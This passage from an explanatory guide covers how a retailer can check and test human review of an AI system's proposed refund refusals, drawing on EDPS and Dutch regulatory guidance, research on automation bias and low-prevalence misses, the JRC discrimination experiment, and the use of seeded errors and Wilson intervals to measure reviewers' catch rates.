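4,800 ÷ 2,000 = 2.4 minutes per refusal

To find out how long a proper check takes, the retailer can time experienced reviewers as they decide about 30 past refusals from the original evidence, with no target to meet. The Dutch authority likewise recommends going through the process several times with the staff who do it. The average time matters more than the typical time because a few long cases can use up hours needed for the rest. If the average is 6 minutes, the retailer needs 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, but has only 80 hours.

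The retailer therefore fails this step, however conscientious its reviewers are. They could properly check 800 refusals and approve the other 1,200 unread. If they chose the 800 at random, they would properly check about 40 of the 100 wrong refusals. They could also rush through all 2,000, with results that are harder to predict. It could close the gap in several ways.

| Option | What the retailer changes | Time per reviewed refusal | Main drawback |
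|---|---|---|---|
| More staff time | 20 reviewers at 10 hours each, or the present 8 at 25 hours each | 6 minutes | 120 extra hours a week |
| Fewer cases | 800 refusals a week instead of 2,000 | 6 minutes | The retailer must pay or otherwise settle 1,200 claims |
| Review of selected cases | Reviewers fully check 800 refusals, and the rest go out without review | 6 minutes | No person checks 1,200 refusals |
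| A narrower check of every case | Reviewers check only one or two points, such as the dates | 2.4 minutes | Errors on other points get through |

At an assumed £20 an hour, the extra staff time would cost £2,400 a week. Reviewers would properly check about 60 more wrong refusals than they would with a full check of 800 random cases. If they catch every error they properly examine, each additional correction would cost £40, about the price of the kettle. A finance department might object to spending that much, but the retailer owes these customers the money.

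Paying small claims without a check saves money only on claims below about £2.10, because a 6-minute check costs £2 and 95% of the refusals are correct. A better way to cut the caseload is to settle more questions before the system proposes a refusal, for example by having it ask the customer for a missing photograph.

Selecting cases can work well if the retailer knows where errors cluster. Suppose the 800 selected refusals include all those for lateness, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers could properly examine 70 wrong refusals instead of 40, with no extra staff time. But the retailer should not describe the remaining 1,200 as reviewed by a person, and where a refusal has serious effects, it may have to give those customers the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions. It also needs to check a random sample of the 1,200 periodically, or it will not notice new errors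 there.

A narrower check of every case is the cheapest option and the easiest to misuse. It suits a known fault, such as the wrong start date, but telling customers "we check every refusal" will mislead them if the check covers only the date.

Nominal hours can also overstate the time available. According to the EDPS checklist, staff should not do other tasks while overseeing a system. A reviewer who answers live chats during those 10 hours may have far less than 2.4 minutes. Waiting for screens to load, waiting for approvals and recording the decision also take up part of the 80 hours.

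### Knowledge and training

The inspector should question reviewers one at a time, without their manager present. The inspector can ask what information the system relies on, which mistakes it often makes and when the reviewer is expected to disagree with it. The reviewer should then demonstrate an override. The Dutch authority describes a manager who sees at once that a monitoring system has linked a poor performance alert to the wrong employee, but cannot correct the error because they have never been told how to make changes in the system.

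A short exercise can test whether reviewers know the policy. Each reviewer decides ten past refusals whose correct answers are already settled, using the original evidence, with no AI proposal and no time limit. Someone who gets three wrong under these conditions is unlikely to do better in 2.4 minutes with a proposed answer on the screen. Reviewers know they are being tested, so the exercise measures their ability but not how carefully they normally work.

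The retailer might require every reviewer to demonstrate an override, name the system's most common known errors and decide at least nine of the ten cases correctly. Disagreement among reviewers is also a sign of failure. If half the team thinks it needs a supervisor's permission to override and the other half disagrees, the instructions are unclear, whatever the written policy says.

Training should use real failures. In its 2025 report, the EDPS recommends showing staff examples of wrong recommendations and telling them how to respond to the most common ones. The retailer should include a case like the kettle in the first hour of training. In its checklist, the EDPS also recommends that organisations re-evaluate their oversight arrangements when they update the system, since the change may make earlier training obsolete. For example, once the developers correct the start date, reviewers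 who still concentrate on dates may miss the new version's errors.

Some decisions require more knowledge than one person can reasonably have. The Dutch authority suggests pairing staff who understand the substance of the decision with colleagues who understand the algorithm. A refund team will rarely need this for a kettle refund, but it may for accounts that the fraud software has closed.

### Consequences

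The last step is to find out what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system. The inspector needs to see the team's targets, its bonus rules and the forms for approving and overriding decisions, and to interview staff confidentially.

Handling-time targets can unintentionally penalise overrides. Suppose approving a refusal takes one click, while reversing it takes a form and a manager's signature that add five minutes. Each override then uses the time the retailer allows for two other refusals, and a reviewer with a daily target of 50 cases will soon notice that overrides make the target harder to meet.

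Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments, had this problem on a much larger scale. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Instructions about outcomes can have a similar effect. The Dutch authority gives the example of an intermediary that tells staff not to decide insurance claims in the policyholder's favour too often. An inspector should treat a monthly limit on refunds the same way.

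Forms that require reasons only for overrides also push staff towards approval. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid an override they think they cannot explain well if they know they must file a report. The Dutch authority cites research on the Polish employment offices, where advisers rarely went against the algorithm. A handbook said that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

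A company can create this imbalance by following only part of the official advice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, recommends a log of overrides with the reasons for each. Further down, it recommends logging all review decisions, including what the reviewer considered. A company that adopts only the first recommendation will require explanations from reviewers who override the AI but not from those who approve everything.

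Asking staff for one short reason whether they uphold or override a refusal, such as "claimed 34 days after delivery, courier record checked", is better than removing the reasons altogether. The retailer needs them to correct the system and to judge whether overrides were justified. At 20 seconds for each of 2,000 refusals, this takes about 11 hours a week, which the retailer must add to its time calculation.

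The retailer passes if reviewers don't lose pay, ranking or standing for justified overrides, and if a justified override takes about as much effort as a justified approval. The retailer can still correct reviewers who make mistakes. The Dutch authority accepts quality checks on reviewers' work but warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. A simple safeguard is to check approvals as often as overrides.

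### An account that support staff could not reopen

In December 2025, Apple locked the account of Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian software developer. The account was about 25 years old and held his family photographs, messages and purchases. Buttfield-Addison (2025) says Apple locked it shortly after he tried to redeem a $500 gift card from a major retailer and the code failed.

He had no trouble reaching a person. But support staff would not tell him why Apple had closed the account, and when he asked them to pass the case to Apple's Executive Relations office, they said this would not change the outcome. A senior adviser suggested opening a new account, but Buttfield-Addison feared that Apple's systems would link it to the old one and disable it too. Friends who worked at Apple tried to help, without success. After several technology publications covered the story, someone from Executive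 Relations took up the case, and Apple restored the account on 18 December. He was told that somebody had apparently already redeemed the card and that his account had been caught up in this.

Buttfield-Addison suspected that an automated fraud flag had closed the account and that front-line staff could not override it. Nobody has confirmed that software alone was responsible. A senior Apple support adviser, quoted anonymously in AppleInsider's *Locked out*, thought it very unlikely that one gift card alone would have triggered the lock. The adviser also said that Apple does not tell support staff exactly why it closes an account, partly so that the details don't leak to people who would use them to get around the rules.

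The support process would fail the power step no matter who or what closed the account, because the staff he reached could not reverse the decision and refused to send the case to the Apple office that eventually did. It would also fail the information step. Keeping fraud rules from front-line staff may be sensible, but a company that does so needs a reviewer who can see the whole file and whom those staff can reach.

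One prominent customer's experience does not show how common the problem is, but complaints about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggest that it is not confined to Apple. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about account bans, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, received more than 750 comments on its first case about a permanently disabled account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that many of these users thought even their appeals had received no human oversight. Some had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support by chat or email, and still could not get meaningful help. Others said that Meta disabled their new accounts for evading the ban, as Buttfield-Addison had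 feared Apple would.

The commenters chose to write in, and the Board did not establish that Meta had closed their accounts wrongly. It upheld the ban in the case it was deciding, which concerned threats against a journalist. The journalist had faced a similar obstacle, though, because Meta reviewed the threatening posts together only after she complained to employees she knew. An inspector should therefore look for the route an ordinary customer's case would take to someone with power, and test it without using personal contacts or the press.

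### The EDPS and Dutch guidance compared

The EDPS and the Dutch authority broadly agree that staff need real authority, usable information, enough time, training and freedom from punishment. Their advice differs in detail, and neither covers the whole inspection. The table uses the Dutch consultation draft of March 2025. The final version followed in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it as covering the same main subjects, including workload and genuine authority to override.

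| Step | EDPS report (2025) and checklist (2026) | Dutch draft guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Written power to override single decisions; power to stop the whole system | Power to overrule single decisions, and a check for practical obstacles |
| Effect | No check that a reversal holds | No check that a reversal holds |
| Information | Confidence scores, plain-language reasons, decisions traceable to their grounds | Access to facts beyond the algorithm's data; ability to add or correct data |
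| Time | Maximum caseload per shift; no other tasks during review; rest after demanding decisions | Time needed, measured before launch; number of cases a day and any required minimum |
| Knowledge | Mandatory training with known failures; periodic decisions without the system | Understanding of the algorithm's inputs, limits and error rate; ability to decide without it |
| Consequences | No fear of consequences for overriding; systemic reviews instead of scapegoats | No negative consequences for rejecting an outcome; care that monitoring does not silence staff |

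The most serious omission is that both authorities concentrate on the moment when a person decides and leave out what happens afterwards. A company could follow both sets of advice and never discover that its fraud software closes accounts again overnight after staff reopen them.

The Dutch draft's guidance on information is more useful to a refund team than the EDPS's, which concentrates on helping staff understand the system's output. That would not help a reviewer whose customer has a receipt that the system never saw. The EDPS gives better guidance on faults that affect many customers, since the Dutch draft encourages staff to report patterns but does not suggest giving them the power to halt the system. The EDPS checklist expressly protects staff from reprisals when they stop the whole system, but not when they override a single decision, which reviewers have to do far more often. The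 EDPS's earlier report fills this gap.

The two approaches to review time complement each other, because a maximum caseload protects reviewers from overload and the Dutch question about a required minimum can reveal a production target. Neither authority gives a number of minutes, and the Dutch authority says there is no ideal figure because it depends on the context. The retailer could set a maximum of 50 refusals a day and satisfy the EDPS's item on quotas while giving its reviewers less than half the time they need. The quota has to be based on the measured review time. At 6 minutes per refusal, two hours a day is enough for 20.

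Neither document settles a company's legal position. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The Dutch authority's guidance addresses organisations more widely, but its announcement of the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), says the guidance does not answer when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially. A retailer can use either document to improve its refund reviews without first deciding whether the law requires it to.

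## Why staff who can intervene often do not, and what helps

A refund team can pass every step of that inspection and still let wrong refusals through. A reviewer who has permission to override, the delivery record and six minutes to decide may still read that the kettle claim came two days late and approve the refusal. Several habits of mind can lead to this, and they need different remedies. More time helps a reviewer who was rushing, but not one who no longer expects to find anything wrong.

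### Trusting the proposal, or starting from it

Green (2021) describes two forms of automation bias in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The reviewer who approves the kettle refusal with the delivery date on the screen makes an error of commission. Green's examples include police in London who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

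An experiment with a language model shows the same weakness in the cases where human judgement matters most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions that the AI had answered with low confidence, 46 correctly and 76 wrongly. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve it on the 76, where they adopted a wrong answer from the AI more than half the time.

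Fluent writing probably makes this worse. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes unnoticed errors in language-model output to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking. In another experiment, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people worked with a language model on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. Researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the model's output. People who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not try to understand the task first. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

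A reviewer who examines the evidence can still go wrong through anchoring, which means starting from the AI's answer and adjusting it too little. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. In a refund queue, a proposal that reads "late" directs the reviewer's attention to the dates. The reviewer may check them carefully but never ask whether the returns deadline applies to a kettle that arrived broken. Timing data would expose reviewers who don't look at the file, but it would miss this mistake.

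### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. After practising with feedback, each student judged 14 blocks of 80 images without feedback. For one group, only 10% of the cells in 12 of the blocks were cancerous, and the students knew this. They missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells in those blocks. Across the experiment, misses fell and false alarms rose when cancerous cells were more common.

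Pooling opinions made the misses worse. When Epping and colleagues took the majority view of seven judgements per image, the group missed more cancerous cells in the 10% blocks than the average student did alone. Simple probability explains why. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of them catch it is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

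If each reviewer catches 70% of errors, a majority of three catches 78%. If each catches 48.9%, the students' average, a majority catches 48.4%, slightly fewer than one person. A company that asks three people to vote on each refusal gains nothing unless each of them catches more than half of the errors. It would do better to take a second look whenever any one of the three objects. Under the same assumption of independence, at least one of three reviewers with the students' average would object to 87% of the errors, but this rule would also flag more correct refusals, and the company would pay for three reviews of every refusal. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers who work through the same queue tend to make the same mistakes.

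Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers can catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors when the system improves. Suppose the retailer's system makes 100 wrong refusals a week and reviewers catch 60, so 40 reach customers. A new version makes only 80, but the reviewers grow less watchful and their catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, so 40 still reach customers. A larger improvement would help customers despite this effect, because if the system made only 20 wrong refusals a week, at most 20 could reach them, even if the reviewers caught none.

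At the retailer only 5% of proposed refusals are wrong, half the proportion in the students' hardest blocks. But the 51.1% figure does not transfer directly to refunds, because recognising a diseased cell takes visual judgement, while a reviewer can check a date against a record. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on systems that pass some cases to people, cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets, so inexperience alone does not explain the effect.

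### Tedium and the feeling that somebody else is responsible

Checking AI decisions for long stretches is dull, and people find ways to make it less so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people trained in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. Some also favoured tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Staff who did the same in a refund queue could miss errors in the tedious files.

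The workshops gathered experiences and ideas for better screens, but did not measure whether people caught fewer errors as a session went on. They make it plausible that tedium leads people to correct fewer errors, but do not show how many fewer. A company can check this in its own data by comparing reviewers' accuracy early and late in a shift.

Automation can also weaken people's sense of control and responsibility, according to research that Green cites, and the drone experiment described earlier suggests the same. At the retailer, a reviewer may think of a refusal as the system's decision, while the developers count on the reviewer to catch mistakes. The kettle's owner then has no protection against a wrong refusal, because each side treats the other as the safeguard.

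### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

The team first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, which stood for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics.

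Each professional then chose between 12 pairs of applicants, with bankers deciding whom to lend to and human resources staff deciding whom to hire. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they chose well. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide without AI, 474 to see the fair system's grades and 477 to see the generic system's. Both AI groups also saw how their system had graded individual characteristics. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

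Even when the AI gave one applicant its strongest possible recommendation, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Their results were no better than those of colleagues who had no AI, and worse than if they had always followed the AI's recommendations.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
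|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Banking: points if the banker had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums done by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums if the recruiter had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the team trained it on the same 528 applicants and did not test it on new ones. The professionals also could not make much use of the information they had, since those who decided alone did no better than chance.

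Despite this apparent independence, professionals who saw the discriminatory advice chose Italian applicants less often. A small push in one direction, repeated over more than 5,700 choices, changes the total even when people ignore most of the advice. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. According to the report's summary, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, but its detailed analysis describes a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias over nationality.

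*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Such distrust can lead reviewers to override too often. Here it led them to override without correcting errors, because they rejected good and bad advice alike, and partly in favour of applicants they already preferred. A company that saw its staff reject nearly half of an AI system's strongest recommendations might well mistake this for evidence that oversight was working.

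In the JRC study, the professionals' statements about how much they had relied on the AI were not significantly related to how often they had followed it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said that they checked AI output at least sometimes. This figure is also self-reported, and the JRC's result is a reason not to treat it as a measure of what people do.

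The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer's view, put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. If the employer's norms favour refusing refunds, a reviewer with this attitude will not see a doubtful refusal as a mistake.

The professionals in the JRC's experiment had to predict how a stranger would behave and could not look up the answer, whereas customer service staff reviewing a refund can often check the delivery record. The results are therefore strong evidence that having a person in the process does not by itself neutralise biased advice, but weaker evidence about errors that a person can detect by checking records.

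### What happened in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, measured how often staff accepted a machine's suggestions. It used data on 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave 1,636 of them an assistant based on a language model, which suggested replies and links to technical documents. Staff could use, change or ignore the suggestions.

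In *Generative AI at Work*, customer service staff followed 38% of the AI assistant's suggestions on average, counting a suggestion as followed if the employee copied it or typed something very similar. The middle half of the monthly figures for individual staff ran from 23% to 50%. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour. The fifth of staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. This suggests that the advice was useful, although the paper notes that the people who followed it most may have been the ones with most to gain.

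The least skilled fifth of staff resolved 36% more problems per hour with the suggestions, but the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The most skilled staff still increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted adequate suggestions to save the effort of writing better replies. Refund departments tend to choose their most experienced people as reviewers, so this group's independence matters most.

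More reassuringly, the study also found that when the assistant failed for a few minutes or hours, staff who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. In the five months after the assistant's introduction, long-serving staff went from following 30% of suggestions to following about the same share as newcomers. That might be due to growing laziness or well-founded trust, and it is impossible to tell which from adherence figures.

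Staff did not follow 62% of suggestions, but this is not an override rate, because ignoring a suggested greeting and typing another does not reverse a decision about a customer. The study also did not record which suggestions were wrong, so it cannot show how often staff caught mistakes. The assistant used a language model from around 2020. Today's systems write far better and make fewer mistakes, which gives staff more reason to follow them and, if the low-prevalence effect holds, less practice at noticing when they shouldn't.

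### Deciding first, and giving reasons

Hiding the AI's proposal until the reviewer has recorded a decision could reduce anchoring. A reviewer who has written "refund" and then sees "refuse" will at least notice the disagreement. In the 122-question experiment, however, seeing the AI's answers brought a large gain in accuracy where the AI was right and no meaningful gain where it was wrong, so hiding them might mainly reduce accuracy on the cases the AI gets right. At the retailer, 95% of the proposals are right, so hiding them could raise the false override rate. Each case would also need the full six minutes.

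The retailer could instead hide the proposal in a random tenth of the queue. Those 200 refusals would take 20 of the reviewers' 80 hours and leave two minutes each for the other 1,800. The retailer would have to measure whether deciding first changes the final outcome, because reviewers can abandon their own answer as soon as they see the machine's.

Requiring a reason with every approval as well as every override would take the retailer about 11 hours a week, and the case for it rests more on argument than on evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving users a way to justify overrides, but their experiment did not test one. A reviewer can satisfy the rule by copying the AI's own reason, so the form should ask for a fact that the AI's proposal does not contain, such as the delivery date. To find that date in the kettle case, the reviewer has to open the record that shows the refusal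 is wrong.

### Showing doubt, and asking for it

General warnings that an AI system may be wrong are easy to add but seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a 2026 randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education* which found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked such warnings and responded better to guidance on checking the results. A label such as "check the courier's delivery date" gives a reviewer a specific step to take.

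Showing the AI's doubts about a particular case is more promising in principle, because it could direct attention to the cases that need it. One way is to show the top two answers, so that people can see there was an alternative. On the 122 questions, this helped people when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. A confidence score can also reassure reviewers about a mistake. If the system assigns high confidence to its mistaken reading that the 30 days run from dispatch, the kettle refusal will get a high score and the reviewer will have less reason to question it.

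Epping and colleagues did the reverse and asked people how uncertain they were. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, and kept the share of cancerous cells in the main task at 20%. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Participants also received feedback on practice images, of which 20% were cancerous in some groups and half in others. Giving probabilities and practising on a balanced set both reduced misses. Adjusting the pooled probabilities with a formula, to offset people's tendency to underestimate rare events, improved the results further.

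A refund team could easily do the same. Half of the cases on which reviewers get feedback would be wrong refusals, perhaps including seeded errors, and the screen would ask how likely it is that a refusal is wrong. The retailer could then send a colleague every refusal that a reviewer rates at, say, 20% or more. A yes-or-no button would record only an approval for a refusal that the reviewer thought was 20% likely to be wrong. The drawback is more false alarms, since reviewers who expect more errors also see some that are not there.

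### Explanations and training

Regulators often ask companies to explain AI decisions to the staff who oversee them. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and others in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one experiment, people trusted the algorithm more even though the explanations had nothing to do with how it worked. Another found that showing people a model's inner workings made them worse at spotting its errors. In the JRC's experiment, professionals who received an explanation with every AI recommendation chose no better than colleagues without AI, though no group received AI recommendations without explanations.

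These findings are about explanations of the algorithm's reasoning, so they don't justify withholding evidence about the claim itself, such as the dispatch and delivery dates in the kettle case.

Training has a mixed record too. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Researchers have also tried to identify the kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong and teach these to users. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why this has not fully succeeded. They found that sizeable groups of error-prone questions exist, so there are patterns to teach, but that automatic methods need to get better at finding them. They also argue that researchers should measure whether users can predict when the model will fail. Teaching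 reviewers about one known fault, such as the wrong start date, should be easier than teaching a statistical pattern, but a company should still test whether they catch it.

### Sending fewer cases to review

Giving reviewers fewer cases leaves more time for each one, and if the company selects the cases well, errors also make up a larger share of the queue. In the earlier example, the retailer chose 800 refusals that contained 70 of the 100 errors, which raised the share of wrong refusals in the queue from 5% to almost 9%. That increase should make reviewers more watchful.

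Sending staff only the doubtful cases does not reduce anchoring, however. The 122 questions in the study were chosen because the AI was least sure of them, and 62% of its answers were wrong. Even with errors this common, people who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. The study also compared two kinds of help, the AI's top two answers and assistance with subtasks. Where the AI was right, people shown the top two answers scored 25.1 percentage points higher than those given help with subtasks. Where it was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly. A company that sends only doubtful cases to its staff should therefore consider what else the screen shows, and could try leaving out the AI's proposal, which is of little use if it is wrong most of the time.

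Using the AI's own confidence to select cases for review also makes the random check of unreviewed cases more important. If the AI gets the start date wrong with high confidence, it will not send the kettle case to a reviewer.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Laws that depend on people to check algorithms may do harm if people are this unreliable. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can judge an algorithm's output well, which most people can't. The documents rarely cite evidence for this assumption, and most of the evidence suggests it is wrong.

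American judges are Green's main example of people who have real authority and use it badly. In several jurisdictions they frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green thinks this leads to a second problem. Oversight sounds like a safeguard, so it makes flawed systems acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about COMPAS, an algorithm that scores offenders' risk of committing further crimes. But in 2016 it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing, provided that they exercised discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks the court should have scrutinised the tool itself. Oversight rules also move the blame from the managers and vendors who chose a system to the front-line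 staff who are supposed to catch its errors.

Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately, resource it and judge it by results, though they concede that it fails easily and that overseers can add errors of their own. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly ambitious levels: taking over when the system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and combining with it so well that person and system do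 better together than either alone. The JRC's professionals fell far short of the third level, but a refund team needs to reach only the second.

Green has the larger body of evidence, which shows convincingly that authority, explanations and instructions to be careful do not by themselves make people good checkers. Other measures may still work. Green notes an exception in an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Epping and colleagues reduced misses by changing only the feedback and the form of the question. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a list of open research questions, but nobody has yet shown that organisations following the whole framework catch more errors than those that do not.

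Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person can find out the right answer. Refund teams ought to do better than Green's judges because a reviewer can look up when a kettle arrived, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's pessimism applies more strongly to customer service decisions where the answer is harder to look up, such as whether an account holder is a fraudster.

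Both sides would ask the retailer for proof from its own queue. If its eight reviewers catch 40 of the 100 wrong refusals, the retailer has to decide whether to run a system that wrongly refuses 60 customers a week. Having a person look at each of those 60 claims does not justify running it.

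## Testing whether staff do intervene

The retailer can test whether its reviewers catch wrong refusals by planting refusals it knows are wrong, having a second person decide the same cases from scratch, sending in test customers, or searching the log for signs that reviewers looked at the evidence. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well the available interventions work. Planted errors measure how often reviewers spot a mistake, while test customers can also check whether the refund arrives.

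### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong decision that the company places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The ICO, the UK regulator, recommended similar "mystery shopping" exercises in its consultation draft, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020). In these, an organisation periodically gives reviewers deliberately misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the AI. The wording in the ICO's current audit guidance is garbled. Read literally, it means that the company supplies the misleading data only if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. That would test something else, so a company should follow the 2020 version.

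The best source of faults is the retailer's own upheld complaints, because the system has already made those mistakes. Suppose the retailer picks five kinds of fault and prepares 12 wrong refusals of each kind, 60 in all. Some should involve missing information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers. Making good errors sometimes meant deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. In a refund queue, the AI's summary could leave out the customer's photograph of the cracked kettle but the file would still contain it, so a careful reviewer would find it.

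Each seed also needs a right answer that nobody who knows the policy would dispute. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores in view. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores but later discarded 8 as invalid tests, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. A refund team that skips this check will mark reviewers down for reasonable decisions.

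A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every seed, so the retailer adds 300 correct refusals as controls. It makes both seeds and controls from copies of old claims, with new names, order numbers and amounts. If only the wrong refusals were copies, staff could learn to spot the copies without noticing the mistakes.

Test claims should not belong to customers who are waiting for an answer. The retailer marks each copy in a field that reviewers cannot see, and the payment and messaging software checks this field so that it sends no money or letters for test claims. The EDPS checklist recommends regular tests of this kind only where they do not affect individuals or impair reviewers' performance, and it recommends recording both accuracy and speed. The retailer should also keep test claims out of its override statistics and the AI system's training data. The ICO's *How do we ensure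 individual rights in our AI systems?* suggests that companies may retrain a system on decisions that staff have corrected, so test claims could easily end up in the training data by mistake.

The 360 test claims are spread over four weeks, which adds 90 a week to the queue. At the current 2.4 minutes each, they take 3.6 hours a week. The retailer should add this time to the reviewers' 80 hours so that they have as much time as before to check real customers' claims. Before the first round, the manager tells reviewers that the queue will sometimes contain test claims and what the results are for, but not when the claims will appear or what they look like.

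If other checks follow the reviewer, the retailer can also count how many seeds get past both the reviewer and every later check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people identify.

### What 42 catches out of 60 can show

Suppose the reviewers overturn 42 of the 60 seeded refusals. The estimated catch rate *s* is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, but another 60 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, works well even for small samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, its limits are:

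(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, this becomes:

(0.732 ± 0.120) ÷ 1.064 = 0.575 to 0.801

The catch rate is therefore probably between about 57% and 80%. If it also holds for the 100 real errors a week, between 20 and 43 wrong refusals reach customers each week. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer here but fails when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If reviewers caught all 60, the formula would give a catch rate of 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%.

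Sixty seeds are enough to show that the team falls short of a fixed target of 85%, since even the upper limit is only 80%. They are too few to show whether a new screen or a training course has raised the catch rate from 70% to 85%, because the rates before and after are both uncertain. The number needed in each round is approximately:

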